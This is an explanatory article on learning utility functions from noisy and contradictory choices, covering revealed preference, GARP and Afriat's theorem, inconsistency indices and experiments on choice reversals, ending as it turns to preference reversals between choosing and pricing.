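# Learning utility functions from noisy and inconsistent human choices

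## What a utility function is and how choices reveal it

A utility function assigns a number to each option a person might choose, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so economists, psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists infer them from choice data, which records the options available to a person and the one they picked. If a tenant chooses a flat by the river over another flat, that is evidence that the flat by the river has higher utility for that tenant. The inference is harder because people often don't pick what they like best, and the same person may pick one flat on Monday and the other on Thursday.

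Economists want utility functions because a function can describe attitudes that a ranking leaves out. *Recovering utility* (2023), for example, describes a family of functions in which a single number represents a person's attitude to risk. Designers of decision aids need each user's utilities, since two users who face the same decision can want different things. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) mentions uses from product websites to clinical decisions. Developers of AI systems show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a utility function, which they call a reward model, to the answers. They then train the system to produce responses that score well on it. According to *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024), researchers still have a limited understanding of what they can learn from such comparisons, even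 when utility is just a weighted sum of an option's features.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose a person choosing between three flats, A, B and C, likes A best and C least. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 express that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1. A utility function is ordinal if its numbers represent only the ranking. For a finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the person can compare any two options and the comparisons never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

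Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully averaged, which is a problem when options involve risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with two coin tosses, one between options with utilities 2 and 4, and the other between options with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four options unchanged, so the new numbers are an equally good ordinal utility function, but the second coin toss now has the higher average, 5 against 3. Evaluating risky options therefore requires cardinal utility, in which the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are also meaningful.

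Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure those gaps with lotteries. A lottery in this sense is any option that yields one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Set u(C) = 0 and u(A) = 1. Offer the person a choice between flat B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and vary p until the person no longer cares which of the two they get. If that happens at p = 0.4, then u(B) = 0.4. The calculation values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

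EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

The lottery over A and C has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. The utility gap between A and B is then 0.6, which is 1.5 times the gap between B and C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions if and only if some utility function represents that person as maximising expected utility. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that a person who likes lottery A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if A, B and C are in order of preference, the person finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two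 the person prefers.

The theorem does not fix the zero point or the unit of the utility scale. Multiplying the utilities of the three flats by 10 and adding 10 turns 1, 0.4 and 0 into 20, 14 and 10, which represent the same preferences over flats and lotteries. Any function a·u + b with a positive a represents the same preferences as u, so utilities cannot be compared across people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two people can rank all the options and lotteries the same way even if the options range from "living hell" to a dream come true for one, and from bad to quite bad for the other.

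### From a choice to an inequality

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson began revealed preference theory, which infers people's preferences from their behaviour. A person who picks A when B was also available reveals that A is at least as good, so u(A) ≥ u(B). Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, use the strict version and write each choice as a difference, u(A) − u(B) > 0. A list of choices then gives a list of inequalities, and learning means searching for a function that satisfies them. Picking one of the three flats gives two inequalities, one for each flat the person passed over. Choices between lotteries also give inequalities. A person who takes flat B over an even chance of A or C reveals that u(B) ≥ 0.5u(A) + 0.5u(C).

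These inequalities depend only on differences between utilities. Adding 7 to every utility doesn't change the differences, and doubling every utility doesn't change their signs. Choice data therefore can't determine the zero or the unit, so a learner (the person or program that makes the inference) picks them by convention. What else the learner can find out depends on the kind of choice. Error-free choices between options with certain outcomes show which option in each pair has the higher utility. Choices between lotteries also show how large one difference is relative to another. Random errors can show this too, if the learner adopts a formula, such as the logit rule, that relates the size of a difference to how often the person picks the better option.

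To infer an inequality from a choice, the learner has to know what other options were available. If it knows only that someone bought an orange, it can't tell what the buyer turned down. The person's preferences also have to stay the same from one choice to the next, or the inequalities won't describe a single function. Scholars also disagree about what a preference is. One tradition, popular among economists, holds that preferences are nothing more than choice behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. If preferences are just choice behaviour, nobody can choose against their own preferences, and a learner has no grounds for discounting any choice as a slip. Methods that treat some choices as errors therefore rely, explicitly or not, on the view that preferences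 are judgements.

### Two data sets about three flats

Suppose the person compares each pair of the three flats ten times. The table gives two possible results.

| Pair | Data set 1 | Data set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A 8, B 2 | A 8, B 2 |
| B against C | B 7, C 3 | B 7, C 3 |
| A against C | A 9, C 1 | A 4, C 6 |

In data set 1, A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C by the widest margin, so the majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C. Of the 30 individual choices, 24 agree with this ranking. Data set 2 differs only in its last row, but its majority choices form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

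### Noise, inconsistency and uncertainty

Noise is random deviation from the choices that would maximize a person's utility function. Someone who prefers A but picks B after skimming the listing has made a noisy choice. If the person never faces that choice again, the record contains no contradiction, and the learner wrongly concludes that the person prefers B.

A set of choices is inconsistent if no utility function, maximised without error, could have produced them all, leaving aside trivial functions that give every option the same value. For example, picking A over B, B over C and C over A is inconsistent. Noise may be the cause, but a person who changes their mind about long commutes halfway through can produce the same cycle without making any errors.

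Uncertainty is what the learner still does not know about the utility function after seeing the data. If the person has compared A with B but has never seen C, C could belong at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, however carefully the person compared A and B. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, represent this uncertainty by giving a person's utility for an outcome a probability distribution. The spread of that distribution reflects the learner's ignorance, so it can be wide even if the person's choices are perfectly consistent. *Bounds for Preference Function Assessment* notes that people's answers to questions about gambles are often inconsistent, and that many utility functions may fit the answers even when they are consistent.

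Whether choices count as inconsistent also depends on which utility functions the learner allows. In a well-known example from the French economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. An ordinal utility function over the four lotteries can represent both choices, but expected utility cannot. With u($0) = 0, the first choice implies 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. People who choose this way violate independence, and many of them don't consider their choices irrational.

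### Why exact agreement leaves only the trivial utility function

A learner that treats every choice in data set 1 as binding can find only the trivial utility function, which gives all three flats the same value. Eight choices require u(A) ≥ u(B) and two require u(B) ≥ u(A), so u(A) and u(B) must be equal. The same reasoning makes u(B) equal to u(C). An 8–2 split therefore has the same effect as a 5–5 split would. Strict inequalities do not help, because no function can satisfy both u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(A).

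Keeping only the majority choice for each pair does not solve the problem for data set 2. Those three choices give u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A), so the three utilities must again be equal.

Contradictory choices do not always lead the learner to assign every option the same utility. If the person wavered between A and B but chose either of them over C every time, the learner could still infer that A and B tie and that C is worse. Nielsen and Jensen (2004) accordingly warn in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* that existing methods "may only identify a trivial utility function" when behaviour is inconsistent. Their two algorithms treat the contradictions as random deviations from a true utility function.

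The trivial function fits consistent data too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes this point about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every way of behaving is optimal, so zero is always a possible answer. The learner can rule it out when the data are consistent because other functions also fit, but it is the only function that fits data set 1.

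Real answers very often fail the exact standard. Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013), in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, re-examined an experiment in which students at the University of Michigan answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. A student might say that an even chance of 1 or 10 more years in good health is worth the same as 4.5 years for certain, which gives the equation u(1) + u(10) = 2u(4.5). Of the 38 students with usable answers, only 3 gave answers that any utility function could fit exactly, assuming that a longer life is never worse. The test was harsh because all 42 equations had to hold exactly, so a student whose answers were off by a few months would fail. Ha and colleagues attributed the failures partly to people not following expected utility and partly to ordinary variation in their responses.

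### Contradictions, search and order

Contradictory choices are the most visible difficulty in learning a utility function. Economists can use Afriat's theorem to test exactly for contradictions in purchases made at known prices, but a failed test alone is not enough to determine what the learner should do next.

Learning a utility function is also hard because there are so many candidates. Three flats can be strictly ranked in six ways and ten flats in 3,628,800, and a cardinal function must also specify the sizes of the gaps between them. For the survival gambles, Ha and colleagues divided 36 years into steps of an eighth of a year, so one student's utility function consisted of 289 numbers. More data does not necessarily solve the problem. According to *Recovering utility*, a learner can pick functions that fit larger and larger sets of choices and still never approach the function that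 generated them. The paper proves that, for choices among uncertain money payments, a monotonicity assumption (roughly, that more money is better) rules this out.

The order of the data can also affect the result. When no utility function could satisfy all of a student's answers, Ha and colleagues added the answers one at a time, in random order, for as long as a solution existed. A different order could have kept different answers and produced a different utility function for the same student. Because this order is arbitrary, a good method would remove its influence. But when a person's tastes change over months, their latest choices are a better guide to what they want now, and a learner that ignores the order loses that information.

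## Checking whether the choices contradict each other

The learner finds contradictions by looking for cycles. The test for choices between pairs of options differs from the test for purchases, where prices give the learner extra information.

### Pairwise choices

The learner can draw a preference graph, with a dot for each flat and, for every choice, an arrow from the flat the person picked to the flat they passed over. The choices are consistent if no path along the arrows returns to its starting point. The test counts each pick as a strict preference, because otherwise a utility function that gives every flat the same utility would fit any cycle.

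To search for cycles, the learner finds an option that no arrow points to, removes it and the arrows leaving it, and repeats. If this removes every option, the order of removal is a ranking that fits all the choices, and any decreasing numbers assigned in that order form a utility function. If the learner gets stuck, every remaining option has an arrow pointing to it from another remaining option. Following those arrows backwards must eventually lead to the same option twice, so the graph contains a cycle.

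The full graphs of both data sets fail the check immediately because arrows run both ways between every pair of flats. With only the majority choices, the learner can remove all three flats from data set 1 but none from data set 2, where every flat has an arrow pointing to it. It would take a statistical test, not just the graph, to judge whether chance alone could easily have produced the cycle in data set 2.

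### Purchases at known prices

A shopper with a fixed budget chooses among a huge number of bundles, where a bundle is a list of how much of each good to buy, but the test draws arrows only between bundles the shopper bought at some point. At purchase i, the shopper faces prices pᵢ and buys bundle xᵢ. Another bundle xⱼ would have cost pᵢ·xⱼ at those prices. Bundle xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, meaning the shopper could have afforded xⱼ but bought xᵢ.

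If xⱼ would have cost less than xᵢ, the shopper could have bought xⱼ and spent the change on something extra. Assuming more is better, the shopper must therefore strictly prefer xᵢ to xⱼ. This assumption also rules out the trivial utility function, which assigns every bundle the same value.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids cycles that contain a strict preference. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xⱼ must not be strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ. With only two goods, the learner can compare purchases two at a time, because any data that pass this simpler test also satisfy GARP (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026). With three or more goods, longer cycles can occur even when no two purchases contradict each other, as in the majority choices of data set 2.

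For example, a person might buy 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, written (2,4), at prices (1,2), and later buy (4,2) at prices (2,1).

| Prices | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

Each time, the person spent 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

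### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP. If xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, then u(xᵢ) ≥ u(xⱼ), and if the preference is strict, then u(xᵢ) > u(xⱼ). A cycle with a strict step would therefore make some bundle's utility greater than itself.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. This means that the function gives every bundle bought at least as much utility as any other bundle the person could have afforded. Economists call a continuous, increasing and concave utility function well behaved. Concavity means, roughly, that people like balanced bundles and that extra units add less and less utility.

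The proof goes through a set of inequalities. In the version that Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give, the learner looks for a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here Uᵢ is the utility of bundle i, and λⱼ is roughly the value of an extra unit of money at purchase j. Such numbers always exist when the data satisfy GARP. If there are no ties, the learner can list the purchases so that none is revealed preferred to one above it, and then work down the list. At each purchase, the learner sets U low enough to satisfy the inequalities that contain the λ of a purchase above, and then sets λ high enough to satisfy the rest.

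The numbers then give a utility function for every possible bundle x:

u(x) = the smallest, over all purchases j, of Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ)

Each of these expressions rises steadily with the quantities in x, and the smallest of several such expressions is continuous, increasing and concave. The inequalities guarantee that u(xⱼ) = Uⱼ. If the person could have afforded bundle x at purchase j, then pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) is zero or negative, so u(x) is at most Uⱼ. No affordable bundle therefore had higher utility than the one the person bought.

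In the worked case the inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. If the second purchase had been (2,6) instead of (4,2), it would still have cost 10 at prices (2,1), but it would have cost 14 at prices (1,2), so the person could not have afforded it the first time. The second inequality would then become U₂ ≤ U₁ + 4λ₁, and the learner could set both λs to 1, U₁ to 0 and U₂ to 3. The utility of a bundle (a, b) would be the smaller of a + 2b − 10 and 2a + b − 7. Any other U₂ between 2 and 4 would also work, so passing the test shows that some utility function fits the choices but does not determine which one.

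According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), GARP follows from assuming only that a person can always find a slightly better bundle nearby, yet under the theorem it guarantees a utility function with much stronger properties. This is possible because purchases from straight budget lines can never reveal a failure of concavity, since if any increasing utility function fits them, a concave one does too.

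The check takes little computation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes two ways to run it on N purchases. One uses Warshall's algorithm, which finds every indirect connection in a graph in a number of steps proportional to N³. The other searches for the Us and λs directly, using a linear programme with 2N unknowns and N² constraints.

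### Measuring how serious the contradictions are

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who wasted a few pennies fails just as one who chose at random does. Economists have therefore proposed several indices of how severe the violations are, each measuring something different.

| Index | What it counts | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | The largest fraction of every budget at which the contradictions disappear | 0.8 |
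| Houtman–Maks index | The most choices that are consistent with each other | 1 of 2 |
| Money pump index | The money a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost index | The cheapest set of revealed preferences to ignore, as a share of spending | 0.1 |
| Swaps index | The average number of available options that rank above the one picked | 0.5 |

Afriat's index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, applies the same fraction e to every purchase. The learner counts xᵢ as revealed preferred to xⱼ only if xⱼ would have cost no more than e times what the person spent on xᵢ. In the worked case, both revealed preferences disappear when e is below 0.8, because 8 is then more than 10e. Above 0.8, both are strict and the contradiction returns. The index is therefore 0.8, and the usual interpretation is that the person behaves like someone who wastes up to 20% of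 their budget.

A cycle is broken once any one of its revealed preferences is removed, so the index depends on the one that takes the smallest reduction in e to remove. If the other bundle would have cost 50% of the budget on one occasion and 60% on the other, the index is 0.6. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can equal 1 when GARP fails, if a revealed preference rests on an exact tie in cost. Suppose the second purchase in the worked case had been (4,3). At prices (1,2) it costs exactly 10, the same as (2,4), while at prices (2,1) it costs 11 and (2,4) costs only 8. The two purchases violate GARP, but the slightest reduction in e removes the revealed preference that rests on the tie, so the index is 1. A related index by the economist Hal Varian allows a different reduction for each purchase, so it shows which purchases are inefficient.

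The money pump index measures the profit a trader could make from the contradiction. The trader buys (2,4) at prices (2,1) and (4,2) at prices (1,2), for 8 each, and sells each bundle to the person for the 10 they were willing to pay. The profit is 4 out of the person's total spending of 20. If there are several cycles, the index averages the profit over them. The minimum cost index measures the lowest cost at which the learner could break every cycle by ignoring revealed preferences. In the worked case, ignoring one of the two is enough, at a cost of 2 out of 20.

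In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester designed the swaps index for choices from any finite set of options, with or without prices. For each possible ranking, they count how many available options rank above the one the person picked and average this count over all the choices. The index is the lowest such average. In the worked case, if the two bundles are the only options, either ranking conflicts with one of the two choices, so the index is 0.5. For the flats, the best ranking in both data sets is A, B, C. It conflicts with 6 of the 30 choices in data set 1 and 11 of the 30 in data set 2, so the indices are 0.2 and about 0.37, respectively.

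In pairwise choices, each conflict requires exactly one swap, so the swaps index gives the same information as the Houtman–Maks index, which keeps 24 choices in data set 1 and 19 in data set 2. The indices differ when the person chooses from all three flats at once. If the true ranking is A, B, C, picking C counts as two swaps and picking B as one, while the Houtman–Maks index counts either as one discarded choice.

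The swaps index is useful for learning a utility function because it also produces a ranking of the options. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this is the person's true ranking if the data include every possible set of options and, for any two options, the person picks the better one more often than the worse when both are available. They also show that Afriat's index has no such guarantee, because it weighs mistakes by the options' prices, and an expensive option isn't necessarily a good one.

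### The cost of computing the indices

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an exact and fast method for computing Afriat's index in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*. The result of the GARP test can change only at values of e where some revealed preference appears or disappears, so the learner sorts those values and tests GARP at the middle one. The result rules out about half the list, and the learner repeats the step on the other half. For n purchases, the running time grows at most in proportion to n^2.376 log n.

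They also prove that Varian's index is NP-hard, so no known method computes it in a manageable time as the data grow. The Houtman–Maks index is harder still, because unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee an answer even within a fixed factor of the right one. Their proof starts from a network of dots and links and turns each dot into a purchase, with prices set so that two purchases contradict each other exactly when a link joins their dots. Finding the largest consistent set of purchases is then the same as finding the largest set of dots with no links between them, a well-known hard problem.

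Breaking every cycle with the smallest possible change is also hard. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem, and Shiozawa (2015), in *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test*, used it to prove that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard. Computing the swaps index reduces to the same problem when all the choices are between pairs. A computer can try every ranking of ten flats, but twenty flats have about 2.4 billion billion rankings.

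The money pump index is hard to compute because it averages over cycles, and ten purchases already allow more than a million of them. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used only cycles of two purchases. But for small data sets, such as those from typical laboratory experiments, integer programming, a standard technique for problems with yes-or-no decisions, computes the Houtman–Maks, Varian and minimum cost indices in a few seconds.

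### How easily random choices pass

A person can also pass the test by luck. If someone chooses between each pair of three flats by tossing a coin, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so they pass 75% of the time. With five flats they pass about 12% of the time, and with ten about once in ten million. The power of a test is its ability to detect choices that do not come from maximising a utility function, and economists usually measure it by how often random choosers fail.

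For purchases, the test's power depends on where the budget lines cross. In the worked case, the two lines cross at (3⅓, 3⅓), and the person violates GARP only if they could also have afforded each purchase under the other budget. A third of each line meets that condition, so someone who picks a point at random on each line fails one time in nine. If prices stay the same while income rises, the lines never cross and nobody can fail. More budgets with more crossings make the test harder to pass by luck.

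GARP is easier to satisfy when there are more goods. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible behaviour that satisfies GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying but stay within bounds. Any cycle that violates GARP must include a step where the person could have afforded the other bundle even though prices, relative to the budget, were higher on average than when they bought it. This requires the other bundle to be concentrated on goods that were relatively cheap. Someone choosing at random among many goods spreads the money across them, and so rarely buys such a bundle.

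Crawford and Tian then simulated random choosers with prices that varied as much as those in supermarket records from Denver. With ten purchases, more than 90% of the random choosers passed once there were nine goods. With fifty purchases, 95% passed once there were twenty goods. A researcher can restore some power by assuming that people choose within separate groups of goods. For 24 goods and ten purchases, dividing the goods into six groups of four cut the pass rate from almost 100% to at most 7%. But the test may then reject a perfectly consistent person whose preferences don't divide up that way.

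A researcher can also check the test's power for one person who has passed. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes an index by the economist James Andreoni and colleagues that measures the smallest change in the budgets that would have produced a violation. If a small change is enough, the test was sensitive, and passing it is evidence that the person's choices are consistent.

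### Consistency in the Netherlands and China

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran one of the best-known large tests. Their 1,182 participants were adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a budget line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into each of two accounts. The computer then picked one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid the participant €0.25 for each point that counted in that round. The budget lines were random, and their slopes varied enough that the lines crossed often.

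The average Afriat index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Only 22.8% of participants had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested. As a benchmark, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked points at random. All of them violated GARP, and their average index was 0.659. More than half the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. On average, the largest consistent subset contained 22.4 of the 25 choices.

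Average scores differed somewhat between groups but were fairly close. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920, and those aged 65 or over averaged 0.843. Participants with low education averaged 0.863, and those with high education averaged 0.899. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, even after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. They interpret this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, although the correlation could have some other cause.

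Consistent choices are not always sensible. A participant who put every point in the blue account in every round would score a perfect 1, even though that account often offered fewer points for the same budget. Since the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, their labels should not have mattered. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, the average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

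Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in another. They gave 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China 22 choices between risky accounts, much like the Dutch ones, and compared the results with two years of each person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables. The average Afriat index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated. The other indices gave the same result. This is evidence against a single general ability to choose consistently, although monthly totals and average prices are a cruder record than choices in an experiment.

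In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores did carry over between tasks. Scores for choices about risk had a correlation of 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger, and 0.31 with scores for choosing food. Consistency may therefore depend more on the setting than on the subject of the choice.

The scores also mean different things in the two settings, despite their similar averages. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets fixed, shuffled the person's spending shares among them 10,000 times, and recomputed the index each time. In the experiment, 77% of participants scored higher than at least 95% of their own shuffled data, but in the supermarket only 23% did. A shopper who spends nearly the same share on meat every month will score about as well after shuffling as before, because shuffling barely changes their data. That shopper may well be maximising a utility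 function, but a high index is weak evidence that they were responding to prices at all.

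## Finding out why the choices contradict each other

The remedy for contradictory choices depends on their cause. If a tenant sometimes misreads a listing, the learner can collect more answers and let the errors average out. If the tenant has no view on which of flats A and C is better, more answers won't produce one. Telling these cases apart requires extra data, usually answers to the same question under slightly different conditions.

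| Cause | Pattern in the choices | Extra data that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Occasional reversals, even when one option is plainly better | Repeats, including questions with an obvious answer |
| Near-indifference | Many reversals on close pairs, few on the rest | Repeats of close and lopsided pairs; an "about the same" option |
| Deliberate randomisation | Mixed answers even when the person knows the question is a repeat | Repeats in a row; an offer to toss a coin |
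| A preference made up on the spot | One answer under one wording or procedure, another under a different one | Rewordings; prices as well as choices |
| No preference | Large swings that bear no relation to the options | Repeats after a delay; an option to abstain |
| A flawed question | Illogical answers, or steady answers to a question the researcher didn't mean to ask | Swapped positions; interviews about what the question meant to the person |

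The reversals in data set 1 seem to come from near-indifference. If A is best and C is worst, the utility gap between them is the sum of the other two gaps, so the tenant should reverse that choice least often. This matches the data, where A and C split 9–1 and the other pairs split 8–2 and 7–3. In data set 2, A and C split 4–6, the closest to even of the three pairs. If the tenant's real rate of choosing A over C were 80%, they would pick A four times or fewer in ten only about 0.6% of the time. This suggests another cause. Perhaps the tenant compares A with C on rent and the other pairs on location.

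The layout of the question is the easiest thing to check. Someone who always picks the flat at the top of the page will produce the 4–6 split if A is at the top four times and C six times. If the learner puts each flat at the top five times, the same habit produces a 5–5 split, which looks like indifference. So the learner has to record the positions as well as balance them.

### How often people reverse the same choice

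According to Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, people's risky choices are about 75–85% consistent on average. This average can hide large differences between people. In an experiment they cite, from Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), noise faded for some subjects as they repeated the same kind of choice, but stayed so high for others that Hey still found it difficult to identify their underlying preferences.

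The rate also depends on what the researcher counts. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 students in Zurich to choose between lotteries in 37 pairs, showing them each pair four times at scattered points in the session. Students gave the same answer all four times in 81% of cases. Any two answers to the same question matched about 90% of the time, which is higher because when one answer out of four differs, half of the comparisons between answers still match. 100 of the 103 students reversed their choice on at least one pair.

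Most reversals came on close pairs. The average student gave mixed answers on 50% of the pairs that an earlier experiment had classed as hard, and on 1.5% of those it had classed as easy. To measure closeness, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, which avoided explaining choices with utilities fitted to those same choices. Across the 37 pairs, the average gap in expected utility correlated with consistency at 0.71. This pattern would be expected if a random disturbance is added to each comparison, since a disturbance of a given size can overturn a small gap but not a large one.

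Questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a 10% and a 20% chance of the same prize, reveal errors that aren't caused by the options being close in value. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli found that 24% of participants changed their answer to at least one such question when the repeats were far apart. Nobody who wants more money has a reason to do that, so the learner can use these questions to estimate carelessness.

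Another way to catch slips is to show people their contradictions and let them think again. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did this with 596 Cornell students who had made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. On average, the students' reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms the researchers examined. But some students may have changed their answers just to look consistent after the researchers pointed out the conflict.

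A person who is exactly indifferent between A and B makes no error by picking A today and B tomorrow. Letting people abstain helps to identify such cases. Dohmen and Gerasimou (*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, 2025) showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each, and let them avoid or defer any choice at a cost. Without the cost, people could abstain just to save effort.

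### Randomising on purpose

Some reversals may be intentional. Suppose a person faces the same choice three times and knows that only one, picked at random, will count. They can hedge by taking the safe lottery twice and the risky one once. An expected-utility maximizer has no reason to do this, because a mixture's expected utility is an average of the two lotteries' utilities and can't exceed the higher one. Someone who strictly prefers the mixture therefore violates independence, and a learner that assumes expected utility will treat their plan as noise.

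The economists Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva published a test of this idea in 2017. Their 80 participants first chose between two lotteries in each of ten pairs. They saw each pair three times, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. Later they answered seven of the pairs three times in a row, and were told so in advance, so anyone who changed an answer could hardly have forgotten the question. In the first part 90% of participants changed at least one answer, and in the second part 71% did. About 29% also chose, at least once, to pay for a coin toss that would decide for them. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that people randomise deliberately.

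Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when an experimenter offers them the chance, but they don't think this explains ordinary inconsistency. Warning participants that choices will be repeated can make them think the experimenter expects them to vary their answers. The noise may also arise as people weigh the options, so that someone who sees the same pair again weighs it afresh and chooses the other option.

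They also dispute Agranov and Ortoleva's finding that utility gaps did little to predict reversals. In the 2017 experiment, the two lotteries' expected values differed by at most $7.25 in the hard pairs and by at least $15 in the easy ones. A statistical analysis that included the labels "hard" and "easy" therefore had little remaining variation in the gaps with which to predict reversals.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested directly whether their Zurich students were randomising on purpose by asking them to choose the mixture they wanted. For each pair of lotteries, a student picked one of five urns with four balls each, which gave the first lottery a probability of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. The students had earlier chosen four times from each pair, so anyone randomising on purpose could have produced the same proportions in both parts. Students asked for a mixture (¼, ½ or ¾) 945 times, and their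 earlier choices showed the same proportions in only 15% of those cases.

An exact match is a demanding standard, but someone who privately tossed a coin for each repeat would still match the intended proportions about 40% of the time. In 61% of the cases where students asked for a mixture, they had picked the same lottery all four times. In about half the cases where their repeated choices had varied, they asked for no mixture. In a later experiment with 221 people, when a coin toss cost money, participants accepted it only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did.

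In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) come to the opposite conclusion. They gave 109 students in Rome ten new pairs of lotteries, showing each pair four times at scattered points and then three times in a row. Switching fell from 34% to 20% on easy pairs and from 38% to 27% on hard ones. They think it fell because consecutive repeats prevent lapses of attention, and they attribute most of the remaining switching to deliberate mixing. Some of the fall may reflect the smaller number of repeats, since a person has fewer chances to switch in three answers than in four.

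Manghi and colleagues also suggest that people switch because they settle on neither lottery and occasionally "try" the one with the high stake. In one pair, the first lottery pays 10 or 30, with a 25% chance of 30. The second has a 50% chance of 30 but a 37.5% chance of nothing. Students switched most when, as here, the lottery with the better chance of the top prize also had the greater risk of paying nothing, and they chose that lottery.

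The data in *Beyond Noise* also fit near-indifference, because two lotteries are close in utility when good and bad features offset each other. Manghi and colleagues first found no link between switching and the difference in expected value, but when they added a measure of conflict to the analysis, larger differences went with less switching.

The urn test is the stronger evidence because it compares what each person said they wanted with what they did. When people reverse a choice on repeats scattered among other questions, a learner can reasonably treat the reversals as mostly error that grows as the options get closer. Telling people that a question will be repeated several times in a row is a poor way to measure that error because it encourages them to hedge.

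### When choosing and pricing disagree

A more persistent contradiction arises when researchers ask for the same preference in two ways. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two kinds of gamble and to put a price on each. The P-bet gives a high probability of a moderate prize, such as a 90% chance of $10. The $-bet gives a low probability of a large prize, such as a 15% chance of $70. Many people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet.

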